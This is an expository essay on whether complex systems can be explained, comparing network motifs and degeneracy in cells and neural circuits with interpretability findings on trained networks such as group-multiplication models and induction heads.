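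Biologists kept most of the genes of unknown function because the cell died or grew poorly without them. They therefore knew that these genes mattered before they knew what the genes did, much as Jonas and Kording knew that 1,560 transistors were necessary for every game. Deleting a gene shows whether the cell needs it, but finding out why takes other experiments, such as identifying the molecules its protein binds or transports.

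The relative has extra genes because the original cells grew into irregular shapes. Pelletier and colleagues reported in 2021 that restoring a normal shape took seven genes together, five of which had unknown or only partly known functions. An experimenter who restored them one at a time could easily have concluded that none of them affected cell shape. The remaining obstacles to understanding a cell this small are genes with unidentified functions and genes that have a visible effect only in combination.

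### One rhythm from many circuits

A small cluster of neurons in crabs and lobsters produces the rhythm that moves food through the stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modeled it with three cells and ran more than 20 million versions of the model, each with a different combination of connection strengths and cell properties. More than 400,000 versions produced a rhythm like the real one, including some with very different settings.

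Many different wirings or parameter settings can produce the same behaviour, which biologists call degeneracy. It makes some ordinary scientific methods unreliable, such as averaging measurements from several animals. Suppose a rhythm needs two connection strengths whose product is 4, and one animal has strengths of 1 and 4 while another has 4 and 1. The averages are 2.5 and 2.5, whose product is 6.25, so a model built from them would not produce the rhythm even though both animals are healthy.

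In the made-up example, the best explanation is the rule that the product must be 4, and a researcher couldn't infer it from either animal's numbers alone. Similarly, researchers can't work out the crustacean circuit's settings from its rhythm, and they can't assume that the settings they measure in one animal hold for the next.

The settings can also change within a single animal. Randi and colleagues note that in the crab circuit, chemical signals strengthen some connections or select which are active, so one wiring diagram contains several possible circuits. Gene networks can be hard to explain at even smaller sizes, since some two-gene circuits have no separable modules and some three-gene circuits can perform many functions.

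### Networks that combine permutations

Researchers who study trained networks can read every weight, and they don't have to deal with drifting molecules or missing measurements. Even so, three teams studied tiny networks trained on a task that mathematicians fully understand and came to three different explanations. This suggests that something besides size makes trained networks hard to understand.

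The task is to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and performing one after another always gives one of the same 120. These permutations form a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Each network receives two permutations, a and b, and has to output their combination, ab. There are only 14,400 possible inputs, and each network has a single hidden layer, typically with 128 neurons.

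Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

On their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer c the score

tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr(ρ(abc⁻¹)),

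where c⁻¹ undoes c, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. In the representation the networks used most heavily, which has 4 × 4 matrices, the trace equals the number of objects that stay in place, minus one. If c is the right answer, c⁻¹ undoes ab completely, all five objects stay in place, and the score is 4. A wrong answer leaves at most three objects in place and so scores at most 2.

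Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence. Scores predicted from this representation and a simpler one explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output. When they removed the part of the hidden layer's activity that corresponded to the 4 × 4 matrix ρ(ab), the prediction error rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.8 that random guessing gives. The networks also showed degeneracy, learning different representations, and different numbers of them, across 50 training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

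Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found that most neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets. One such set contains the 24 permutations that move object 1 to place 5. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the simpler representation, where each "matrix" is 1 or −1.

A neuron can test whether a combination moves object 1 to place 5 by adding two numbers. Each place has its own number: 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The neuron receives the number for the place where the first permutation puts object 1, and the opposite of the number for the place from which the second permutation moves an object to place 5. If the two places match, the sum is zero and the combination moves object 1 to place 5. Otherwise, the sum is positive or negative. The neuron outputs only positive sums, so a second neuron with the signs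 reversed covers the negative ones. Tests for all 25 pairings of an object with a place can together identify any permutation.

This account led to a prediction that the other did not. If neurons test for exact cancellation, replacing their usual output rule, which turns negative sums into zero, with one that makes them positive should reduce error. Stander and colleagues made this change, and the average error fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Removing the neurons that didn't fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks.

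Most of the earlier evidence also fitted the new account. The number of objects that ab and c send to the same place equals the number that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, which is the trace plus one. The two algorithms therefore rank every answer identically, so nobody can tell from the output alone which one a network uses. Stander and colleagues concluded that even here it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

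Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but missed how the neurons work together. The 4 × 4 matrices shuffle a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Each neuron handles one ordered pair of these vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. Any weight pattern that satisfies both earlier descriptions must come from a set of vectors like this.

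The new account also explained why networks learn this representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size, a pattern Chughtai and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues showed that the smallest suitable set of vectors for the other representation has ten members, so its circuit needs at least 100 neurons.

They then test their explanation harder by using it to prove how accurate a network is. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the margin by which the correct answer outscores every wrong one. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised network's. If that difference is smaller than the margin, the real network must be right. The idealised network is so symmetrical that running it on one input is enough to check it on all 14,400.

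Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, and took about a third as long as trying every input. For roughly half, it could guarantee nothing. Many of those networks differed from the explanation in identifiable ways, such as lacking neurons for some of the pairs. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined. A similar program based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network, though they acknowledge they may have been too pessimistic in turning that explanation into a proof.

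They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew could not be using the coset algorithm as described. The results pointed in the same direction as before. An explanation can therefore correctly predict the effects of several interventions and still be wrong about the mechanism, so passing the intervention test is weaker evidence than it seems.

More recent work builds on both earlier accounts. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds approximate cosets in networks that do clock arithmetic, and *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the matrix and coset descriptions. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any finite group, training almost always makes each neuron specialise in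 a single representation.

That theorem is a design principle, like the one Yi and colleagues proved for perfect adaptation. It applies to networks that train on every possible input and have neurons that square their inputs, unlike the networks in the dispute. He and colleagues also show how the neurons jointly produce the right answer, but only for groups in which the order of the two elements makes no difference, which excludes the permutations of five objects.

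Knowing all the weights was enough to determine what each neuron computed, but not which description of those computations was right or whether that description was complete.

### Are small systems a fair test?

Someone who thinks size is the main barrier could reply that these systems are hard to explain for reasons that don't apply to trained networks. The clearest example is the worm *C. elegans*. Randi and colleagues suggest that signalling by drifting molecules may suit it particularly well because it is so small, and that the same signals might be slower or weaker in a large brain. Trained networks have no such hidden signals, and nothing like the minimal cell's unidentified chemistry.

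Each part of a small system may also have to do more than one job, as in the toy network that had to fit five features into two dimensions. A larger network might therefore be easier to explain, at least if its task stayed the same. But developers train larger models on more text and expect them to do more, so a larger model may have to reuse its parts just as much.

Large systems may also allow useful averages that small ones don't. A three-cell circuit has too few parts for an average to mean much. Large models might have summary variables like the temperature of a gas, and failure to find such variables in small systems would not be evidence that large models lack them.

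The group networks might also be unusual because their task is pure algebra. Anyone can recognise a feature for Texas by reading the texts that activate it, but recognising a coset requires knowing group theory. On the other hand, Stander and colleagues had advantages that nobody has with a language model. They could test every input, and mathematicians had already worked out the structure of the task in detail.

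These replies work well for the worm and the minimal cell, but less well for the chip and the group networks, where researchers had complete access and still chose unhelpful variables or couldn't decide between rival descriptions. Those problems don't depend on a system being small. None of the five cases shows that size is harmless, since a large system could have all the same problems and many more parts. But extra parts add much less work once someone has found the right variables. An engineer could explain a version of the 6502 with registers twice as wide in almost the same words, even though there would be many more transistors to break one at a time.

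## Recurring circuits in cells

Motifs are small wiring patterns that occur in a network far more often than in randomised networks used for comparison, and they could make a large network easier to explain. *Network Motifs: Simple Building Blocks of Complex Networks* (Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues, 2002) gave the idea its general form and reported motifs in networks from biochemistry, neurobiology, ecology and engineering. The choice of randomised network strongly affects which patterns count as motifs, since a pattern can be unusually common compared with one kind but not with another.

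### Counting against chance

To test whether a pattern is a motif, researchers count how often it occurs in the real network, build many randomised versions of the network, and count the pattern in each of those. They then compute

z = (observed count − mean randomised count) / standard deviation of the randomised counts.

If z is near zero, the pattern is about as common as expected by chance. If z is well above 2 or 3, the kind of randomness the researchers chose is a poor explanation for how common the pattern is.

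Alon's textbook analyses a map of *E. coli* with 424 nodes and 519 arrows. Each node is an operon, a group of neighbouring genes that the cell copies into a single strand of RNA. The simplest null model places the arrows at random. Each arrow then has a 1 in 424 chance of pointing back to the operon it came from, so a random network should contain about 519/424, or 1.2, self-regulating operons. For rare events like these, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the mean, or 1.1. Wentworth reports in *Book Review* that the real network has 40 self-regulating operons. That is about 35 standard deviations above the mean for a random network.

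The textbook's other main example is the feed-forward loop, in which a transcription factor X regulates a second factor Y, and both regulate a target Z. There are about 424³ ways to pick an X, a Y and a Z, and any particular arrow is present with probability 519/424². The loop needs three arrows, so the expected number of loops is

424³ × (519/424²)³ = (519/424)³ ≈ 1.8.

Alon gives 1.7 ± 1.3, the small difference being due to rounding. The real network has 42 loops, so z is about 31.

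This comparison is too weak a test, because in the real network a few transcription factors control very many operons, while most operons control nothing. Suppose X and Y each control 100 of the 424 operons, and X also controls Y. Even if both sets of targets are random, they will share about 24 operons (100 × 100 ÷ 424), each of which completes a feed-forward loop. The single arrow from X to Y therefore creates more than ten times as many loops as Alon's null model predicts for the whole network.

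A fairer null model keeps each operon's number of incoming and outgoing arrows and randomises only which operons they connect. A course text, *Analysis of feedforward loops*, describes the procedure as cutting every arrow in half and tying each loose head to a randomly chosen tail. Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues (2002), in *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli*, made 1,000 randomised networks that kept each operon's arrow counts. They also classed a loop as coherent if X's direct effect on Z has the same sign as its indirect effect through Y, and incoherent if the signs differ.

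They found 34 coherent loops, where the null model predicted 4.4 ± 3 (z of about 10), and six incoherent loops, where it predicted 2.5 ± 2 (z below 2). The coherent loops are still far more common than chance would predict, but two-thirds of their original z came from ignoring the hubs.

The stricter null model also rules out one of the signs Wentworth lists that real networks are not random, the near absence of feedback loops among different genes. More than 80% of Shen-Orr and colleagues' randomised networks had no such loops either, so their absence from the real network needs no special explanation.

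Two other patterns did pass. One, called a bi-fan, is a pair of operons that share the same two regulators. The map contains 203 of these pairs, compared with an expected 57 ± 14. The other is a transcription factor that controls a group of operons with no other regulator. Large groups of this kind included 68 operons, compared with an expected 28 ± 7. A cell could use such a group to switch genes on in order. As the factor builds up, it first activates the operons that need the least of it, and as it fades, those operons are the last to switch off. This may explain when *E. coli* makes each part of its flagella, the filaments it swims with.

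According to Shen-Orr and colleagues, the over-represented patterns remain highly significant even if a quarter of the map's connections are removed or rearranged. They also found that 85% of the loops in their map were coherent, which they took as a hint of functional design, but this finding has held up less well. *Analysis of feedforward loops* gives proportions from Alon's 2007 review, in which only about 55% of the known *E. coli* loops were coherent.

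### How a loop can ignore a short signal

A motif is useful to a biologist only if it reveals something about behaviour. The best example is the coherent feed-forward loop in which X and Y activate Z only together, which engineers call an AND gate. *E. coli* has such a loop for digesting the sugar arabinose. X is Crp, which becomes active when glucose is scarce, Y is the factor AraC, and Z is the operon for the enzymes that break arabinose down.

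When X becomes active, the cell starts to make Y at some rate β. It also loses Y at a rate proportional to the amount present, because the protein breaks down or because the cell grows and dilutes it:

dY/dt = β − αY.

Y stops rising when production and removal balance, at the steady level Yst = β/α. Starting from none, the level after time t is

Y(t) = Yst (1 − e^(−αt)).

Z switches on when Y reaches a threshold K. Setting Y(T) = K and solving for T gives the delay:

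T = (1/α) ln[1/(1 − K/Yst)].

Suppose Y has a half-life of 60 minutes, so α = ln 2/60, or about 0.0116 per minute, and the threshold is 20% of Y's steady level. Then T is about 19 minutes. If X is active for only 10 minutes, Y reaches 11% of its steady level and the cell never starts making Z.

Z switches off without this delay because its production needs X as well as Y, so it stops as soon as X becomes inactive, however much Y is left. Shen-Orr and colleagues compare this circuit with a simple chain in which X activates Y and Y activates Z. The chain also filters out short signals, but it is slow to stop because Y has to decay from its steady level to the threshold. With the same numbers, that takes (1/α) ln(Yst/K), or about 139 minutes, during which the cell keeps making enzymes it no longer needs.

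The filter can let short signals through if they come close together, because some Y remains for a while after X switches off. After a 15-minute pulse and a 5-minute gap, a second pulse switches Z on in about 5 minutes rather than 19. The delay also depends heavily on the threshold. It is an hour if the threshold is 50% of Y's steady level, and more than three hours if the threshold is 90%. If the threshold is above the steady level, Z never switches on.

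Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon tested the prediction in living *E. coli* in 2003 by suddenly raising or lowering the signal to Crp and measuring how the arabinose genes responded. *Modeling gene regulatory network motifs using statecharts* recounts that the system switched on after a delay but switched off without one, as predicted. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but weaker evidence about why the bacterium has the loop. *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* (2026) still treats the idea that these delays help filter noisy inputs as a hypothesis, although it notes that other work has shown coherent loops reducing noise.

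In one kind of incoherent loop, X activates both Z and a repressor of Z, so the cell starts making Z at full speed and cuts back once the repressor has built up. This produces either a pulse of Z or a faster rise to its final level than in a simple circuit with the same final level. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2018) report in *Large-Scale Functional Analysis of CRP-Mediated Feed-Forward Loops* that experiments have confirmed the faster response in *E. coli*'s system for digesting galactose, another sugar.

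So in two well-studied cases, someone who knew the loop and a few facts about it could have predicted how the genes would behave over time. This explanation is very short and passes the intervention test. Researchers disagree about how many other loops it covers.

### Loops that nobody selected

Alon and colleagues suggested that motifs are common because natural selection favoured what they do. In 2004 Artzy-Randrup and colleagues objected that the null models left out ordinary constraints on wiring. Neurons, for example, connect mostly to near neighbours, and if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A is probably close to C. So triangles would be common in such a network even if they did nothing useful.

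Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because it doesn't determine which way the arrows point. Three arrows around a triangle can point in eight combinations, of which six make a feed-forward loop and two make a feedback loop. If the directions were random, 40 feed-forward loops would come with about 13 feedback loops, but the 2002 map of *E. coli* has none. The choice of null model can still change which pattern stands out. *Network motifs: structure does not determine function* (Ingram, Stumpf and Stark, 2006) reports that when researchers allowed for distance, the bi-fan replaced the feed-forward loop as the most prevalent motif in both *E. coli* and yeast.

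In *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks*, Konagurthu and Lesk (2008) argued that hubs alone account for both the many feed-forward loops and the few feedback loops. A typical hub has many outgoing arrows and few incoming ones. If a hub has 20 outgoing arrows and two incoming, a new arrow added at random between two of its neighbours is about ten times as likely to complete a feed-forward loop as a feedback loop. They compared eight networks with randomised versions that kept each node's number of arrows, and found almost no pattern clearly more common than expected by chance.

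One of their networks was Shen-Orr and colleagues' map of *E. coli*. They counted the same 40 loops in it, but the randomised networks had an average of 24.1 ± 12.3, which lowers z to 1.3.

| Source | Null model | Loops counted | Observed | Expected | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Book Review* | Arrows scattered at random | All | 42 | 1.7 ± 1.3 | 31 |
| Shen-Orr and colleagues | Each operon keeps its number of arrows | Coherent | 34 | 4.4 ± 3 | 9.9 |
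| Shen-Orr and colleagues | Each operon keeps its number of arrows | Incoherent | 6 | 2.5 ± 2 | 1.8 |
| *Analysis of feedforward loops* | Each operon keeps its number of arrows | All | 42 | 7 ± 5 | 7 |
| Konagurthu and Lesk | Each operon keeps its number of arrows | All | 40 | 24.1 ± 12.3 | 1.3 |

The last four rows should roughly agree, because they use nearly the same data and nominally the same null model. Konagurthu and Lesk call the discrepancy surprising and got similar results with a second method of randomising. One possible cause is duplicate arrows. Joining loose ends at random sometimes puts two arrows between the same pair of operons, and if both operons are hubs, all their shared loops would be counted twice. Shen-Orr and colleagues rule out duplicates in describing their method, but Konagurthu and Lesk don't mention them.

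Later work mostly supports the higher values of z. Gorochowski, Grierson and di Bernardo (2018), in *Organization of feed-forward loop motifs reveals architectural principles*, found significantly more feed-forward loops than expected in all ten networks they examined, including the gene networks of *E. coli* and yeast. They take this as a sign that the loop may be a generic building block with an important function. But the ten also include an email network, an air traffic network and the votes in Wikipedia's administrator elections, where ignoring short pulses has no obvious benefit. A pattern can evidently be over-represented for reasons unrelated to the function biologists have proposed for it.

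The 42 loops are also not all independent. *The 42 feed forward loops in the E. coli transcriptional regulatory network* lists seven that share the regulators Fnr and ArcA and differ only in their target. A single mutation that stopped Fnr from regulating ArcA would destroy all seven, and they could have arisen from a single mutation that established that regulation.

Camas and Poyatos (2008), in *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?*, tried to separate loops that selection probably favoured from those that would have arisen anyway. For each factor in the Y position, they divided the number of loops it forms by the maximum possible. A factor with two regulators and five targets could take part in ten loops, so if it takes part in three, its score is 0.3. Factors with few targets scored much higher than the null model predicted, and scores fell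 as the number of targets rose. Most loops between hubs were about as common as expected by chance.

They then looked for more mundane explanations of the high scores. In 34 of the 232 loops in their map, a factor with few targets regulates an operon next to its own on the chromosome. Two neighbouring operons can share a stretch of DNA where regulators bind, so one binding site may complete a loop. Another 40 loops involve a factor with few targets but no such neighbour. Gene copying during evolution could explain at most 15 of these, even on generous assumptions, which leaves 25. Crp is the top regulator in 20 of the 25, and the targets tend to have closely related functions. For instance, the arabinose regulator controls two kinds of pump that bring arabinose into the cell.

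Camas and Poyatos conclude that selection probably favoured a substantial group of loops, but that only a small subset of each kind of motif produces the statistical excess. This is the most convincing position in the dispute, because it rests on what individual loops do as well as on how many there are. It also makes the statistics less useful as a shortcut, since a biologist can infer from a high z-score that some of the loops deserve attention, but not which ones.

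### One wiring pattern, many behaviours

For explaining cells, whether all copies of a pattern work the same way matters more than why the pattern is common. The course text shows how easily they can differ. If either X or Y is enough to switch Z on (an OR gate), the coherent loop switches Z on without delay but switches it off after a delay. The arabinose loop has the same arrows and signs but the opposite timing.

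Ingram and colleagues studied the bi-fan, in which two regulators both control the same two genes. They modelled the binding, copying and protein production with about 30 equations, and tested the model with steady signals and hour-long pulses. One version passed its two inputs through to its two outputs. Another acted as an AND gate and a third as an OR gate, although those two had identical arrows and signs. They concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behaviour and that a wiring diagram offers little insight without measured rates. They acknowledge that much of the variation was to be expected because they had varied the details that produce it.

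Payne and Wagner (2015), in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, examined every possible circuit of three genes in a simplified model. Each gene is either on or off, and its next state depends on the current states of all three genes. Three genes have eight combined states, so the rule for one gene lists eight next states, and the rules for a whole circuit list 24. That makes 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible circuits. Many of them have the same wiring, meaning the same genes regulate each other, and there are only 104 wiring patterns if the genes' labels are ignored.

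They defined a function as a starting state paired with the stable state the circuit reaches from it, or a set of such pairs. Every wiring pattern had at least 12 functions, and the median pattern had 994. The feed-forward loop had 64. Degeneracy was also common, since 77% of all the functions could be performed by more than one pattern.

The figure for the feed-forward loop shows a weakness in the definition, because three genes with no arrows between them have the same 64 functions. The measure therefore misses whatever the loop is supposed to do, which in the arabinose case is to affect how long it takes to reach the final state. Payne and Wagner also ignored whether an arrow activates or represses, and they note that including the signs would give more patterns, some with fewer functions each.

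One of their results even supports Wentworth's argument that few designs can do a demanding job. On average, 89% of the wiring patterns could perform a given function, but only 42% could perform a given pair of functions. The more functions were combined, the fewer patterns could perform them all.

Ahnert and Fink (2016) replied in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*. They used the same 104 patterns and on-off model, but asked what kind of behaviour each pattern allows. In a feed-forward loop, nothing in the circuit regulates X, so X takes a fixed value after one step. Y depends only on X, so it is fixed a step later, and Z a step after that. Whatever the rules and the starting state, the circuit settles into a single steady state. Three genes in a feedback loop can also settle, but under some rules they repeat a cycle of two, three or six steps, and the outcome can depend on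 their starting state.

Ahnert and Fink also compared 13 of the patterns with their frequencies in four real networks, including the worm's nervous system and the gene networks that guide the development of fruit flies and sea urchins. Patterns that allow more varied behaviour tended to be rarer. The two sides are less opposed than their papers' titles suggest, because the arrows can show that a circuit will settle down rather than oscillate, but not which genes will end up switched on.

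Yang and colleagues ran the broadest test in a real cell. They searched two databases for feed-forward loops with Crp as the top regulator and found 393. To control the level of cyclic AMP, the molecule that activates Crp, they used a mutant strain that could neither make it nor pump it out. They measured the activity of the target genes over a range of cyclic AMP doses and got clear responses for 202 of the loops.

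All eight combinations of activating and repressing arrows were present, and the type of loop was a poor guide to the response. When Crp activated both the target and a repressor of the target, some targets became more active as the dose rose, some became less active, and others peaked at a middle dose. Genes with similar responses tended to have similar jobs, and a gene's job was a better guide to its response than its type of loop. Most genes for importing alternative sugars switched on above a certain dose, while many genes for coping with acidity or regulating iron became less active as the dose rose.

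Yang and colleagues measured how responses varied with dose, not how they changed over time, so they did not test the delay directly. Unknown regulators may also have influenced some of the targets. In half of the 202 loops, the target was already known to have at least one more regulator under Crp's control, so the three-gene loop was only part of a larger circuit.

Motifs overlap like this throughout the network. Gorochowski and colleagues found that feed-forward loops share genes with one another much more often than they would by chance. They also describe simulations by Burda and colleagues, who evolved artificial gene networks to perform set tasks. For simple tasks, each motif in the evolved network had a separate job. For harder tasks, the motifs worked as parts of a larger system, and researchers could understand a motif's job only in its context.

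Even so, once biologists know a feed-forward loop's wiring pattern, they need only a few more facts to predict its behavior. These are which of 16 versions it is (eight combinations of signs times two kinds of gate) and the one removal rate and one threshold ratio that determine its delay. Finding these facts takes longer for a larger network, but only in proportion to the number of loops, as long as few outside influences act on each loop. The Crp loops were difficult because biologists did not know all of these facts or all the outside influences.

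### Circuits that never reach the textbook

The textbook's selection problem remains even if its circuits hold up well. One reader of Wentworth's review pointed out that some mechanisms may be much more opaque than others, so we might learn little from the book about, for example, whatever in John von Neumann's brain allowed him to found the study of cellular automata.

Another reader noticed a similar bias in the maps themselves. A map contains only the links that someone has detected, and tangled arrangements are harder to detect, so an incomplete map looks simpler than the cell. The history of the *E. coli* map partly supports this. Shen-Orr and colleagues had 577 interactions and 40 feed-forward loops. By 2018 biologists knew of 393 loops under Crp alone, and many of these overlapped. A third reader objected more basically that tangled computer code isn't random either. It is hard to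 follow because everything in it depends on everything else, and a high z doesn't rule that out.

Wentworth replied to the first reader that there will be systems nobody understands until biology is finished, and that this doesn't make them opaque. He thinks the book gives people reason to expect that an unfamiliar biological system will turn out to be understandable. The main evidence that a particular system is opaque would be that people had tried and failed to understand it.

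This is a reasonable answer to anyone who treats every gap in knowledge as proof of hopeless complexity. But it makes the claim hard to test, because a failed attempt can always count as unfinished. It would help to know how many attempts have failed, but textbooks and journals rarely report failures. A count of unexplained genes is a poor substitute, since nobody has studied some of them closely.

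The number of uncharacterised genes in *E. coli* has fallen slowly. *The Orphan Gene ybjN Conveys Pleiotropic Effects on Multicellular Behavior* (2011) put it at around 2,000 of 4,377 and said that biologists were working out about 30 a year, a rate at which the rest would have taken more than 60 years. In 2019, Ghatak and colleagues listed 1,600 uncharacterised genes, 35% of the total, including 111 with no evidence of function, even indirect. The two counts use different criteria, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of progress.

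Ghatak and colleagues also found that the unexplained genes tend to be less active than the rest. Some may matter only in conditions that laboratories seldom recreate, so biologists would have had little chance to see what they do. The explained genes would then be an unrepresentative sample, though not necessarily simpler than the unexplained ones.

More recently, *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (2023) estimated that about 30% of *E. coli*'s genes remain incompletely characterised. It used a neural network to predict what the unexplained proteins do, and the network assigned a type of chemical reaction to 464 of the 1,569 proteins examined. Experiments would have to confirm each prediction, and even a correct one would identify only the reaction, not when the cell needs it or which circuits control it.

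## Recurring circuits in trained networks

Biologists look for motifs by counting patterns in a sparse map, but that doesn't work on a trained network, because nearly every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. A layer of 20 neurons followed by a layer of 10 always contains 8,550 bi-fans (190 pairs of senders times 45 pairs of receivers). Training the network or shuffling its weights doesn't change this count, so it can't show what the network has learned. A plain layered network also has no feed-forward loops, because the direct arrow from X to Z would have to skip Y's layer. Transformers allow such skips, since each layer adds its output to a running total that every later layer takes as input.

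### Choosing which links to count

Researchers therefore have to decide which connections matter. The simplest way is to keep the largest weights and ignore the rest, but a large weight from a rarely active neuron has very little effect. Another way is to block each connection and measure how much the output changes. That change depends on the input, so this method gives a different map of the important connections for every prompt.

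They also need a null model. *Weighted network motifs as random walk patterns* (2020) describes the choice of null model as fundamental and often careless. Shuffling the weights within each layer keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. An untrained network of the same design shows which patterns come from the design and from how engineers set the starting weights. A shuffle that also keeps each neuron's number of strong links removes the effect of hubs, which accounted for much of the apparent excess in *E. coli*. A convincing motif would be more common in the trained network than in any of these three null models.

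Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019), in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, counted connection patterns in a network of only 65 units, which learned to sort artificial data into four classes. They treated weights near zero as missing links. After training, two four-unit patterns were unusually common with all three methods of setting the starting weights. One was the diamond, in which one unit feeds two others that both feed a fourth. Both patterns are also common in the networks of proteins that carry signals inside cells. But with two of the methods, the patterns were already unusually common before training. Zambra and colleagues acknowledge that the layered design may produce them without learning.

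Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2024) ran a larger study, *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*. They trained 350 networks to work out the forces a simulated hawkmoth needs to hover, then repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained the rest. The z-scores were close to zero while the networks were still dense. With 98% of the weights gone, every pattern they counted was far more or far less common than in random networks, typically by more than ten standard deviations. The 350 networks had similar profiles, although each had started from different random weights.

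The random networks had the same number of neurons and links in each layer, but the number of links per neuron could vary. For some patterns, the result depends only on how the links are distributed among neurons. One such pattern was two links arriving at the same neuron. A neuron with k incoming links has k(k − 1)/2 such pairs. Suppose 20 links enter a layer of ten neurons. If each neuron receives two, the layer contains ten pairs, but if two neurons receive ten each, it contains 90. A high z for this pattern therefore shows that the network has hubs, neurons with many more incoming links than others.

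This is weak evidence for motifs in the biologists' sense. Both studies used small networks on simple tasks, and neither linked a pattern to a function in the network.

### Two heads that copy

Interpretability researchers usually work in the other direction: they find a circuit that does something, then look for it elsewhere. The best-documented example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before, so that after "A B … A" the model predicts "B". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines induction heads in 34 transformers.

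The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. Take the string A B C A, where each letter stands for a token. The first head copies each token's identity one place to the right. B's position now holds the information "after A", C's position holds "after B", and the last position holds "after C". The second head, the induction head, works at the last position, where the current token is A. It attends to the position that holds "after A", which is B's, and copies B into the prediction. The rule is the same whatever A and B are, so the circuit also works on strings that never occurred in training. One layer of heads isn't enough, because without the first head, nothing at B's position shows that A came before it.

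To find induction heads, researchers give the model s random tokens followed by the same tokens again, so that knowledge of language is no help. A common score is

score = [a(s+1 → 2) + a(s+2 → 3) + … + a(2s−1 → s)] / (s − 1),

where a(p → q) is the share of its attention that the head at position p gives to position q. A perfect induction head scores 1. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the best head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

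Olsson and colleagues also suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use its prompt to improve its predictions. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) early in training, and induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models showed neither change, but they improved too when the researchers altered the design so that a single head could take account of the preceding token. Removing induction heads from small models made only of attention layers eliminated almost all of the advantage. For large models, the researchers had mainly correlational evidence, and they presented the claim as a hypothesis.

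Later work supports the part about copying. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested models with up to 7 billion parameters for copying and found a group of three to six induction heads in each. Removing the group damaged copying much more than removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models with 1.7 billion parameters a built-in copying mechanism. These models developed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and copied better. This fits Wentworth's functional argument, since the circuit is common where the task demands copying and much rarer where another mechanism does the copying.

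The broader claim has held up less well. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested 12 models on prompts that gave ten examples of a task and then a new case. Accuracy depended mostly on function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Earlier experiments had suggested that induction heads mattered more, partly because some heads do both jobs. Induction heads also affected the 500th-token measure of in-context learning more than they affected accuracy on tasks.

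Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, so copying might still be a necessary stage of training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a model with a billion parameters and ignoring its errors on any token that an induction head could have predicted. Its accuracy at repeating random strings was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. On 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples, it scored 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The model still had some weak induction heads, so the experiment doesn't prove that induction heads are unnecessary, but it makes a central role unlikely.

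In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried the reverse by adding copying exercises to the training text. Induction heads became more active, but the models did not get consistently better at learning from examples.

Induction heads therefore explain literal copying well but the rest of in-context learning poorly. Even the explanation of copying is incomplete. Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models. In the smallest model in *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the layer of neurons alongside the best induction head damaged copying more than removing the head itself.

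### Curve detectors and universality

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, that similar features and circuits form in different models. Curve detectors, for example, appear in several image models. There is also repetition within a single model. In InceptionV1, each curve detector responds to a curve facing a different way, and the detectors' incoming weights are roughly rotated copies of one another. A description of one detector therefore mostly describes the others too, which helps explain how a few sentences can describe a circuit with 50,000 parameters.

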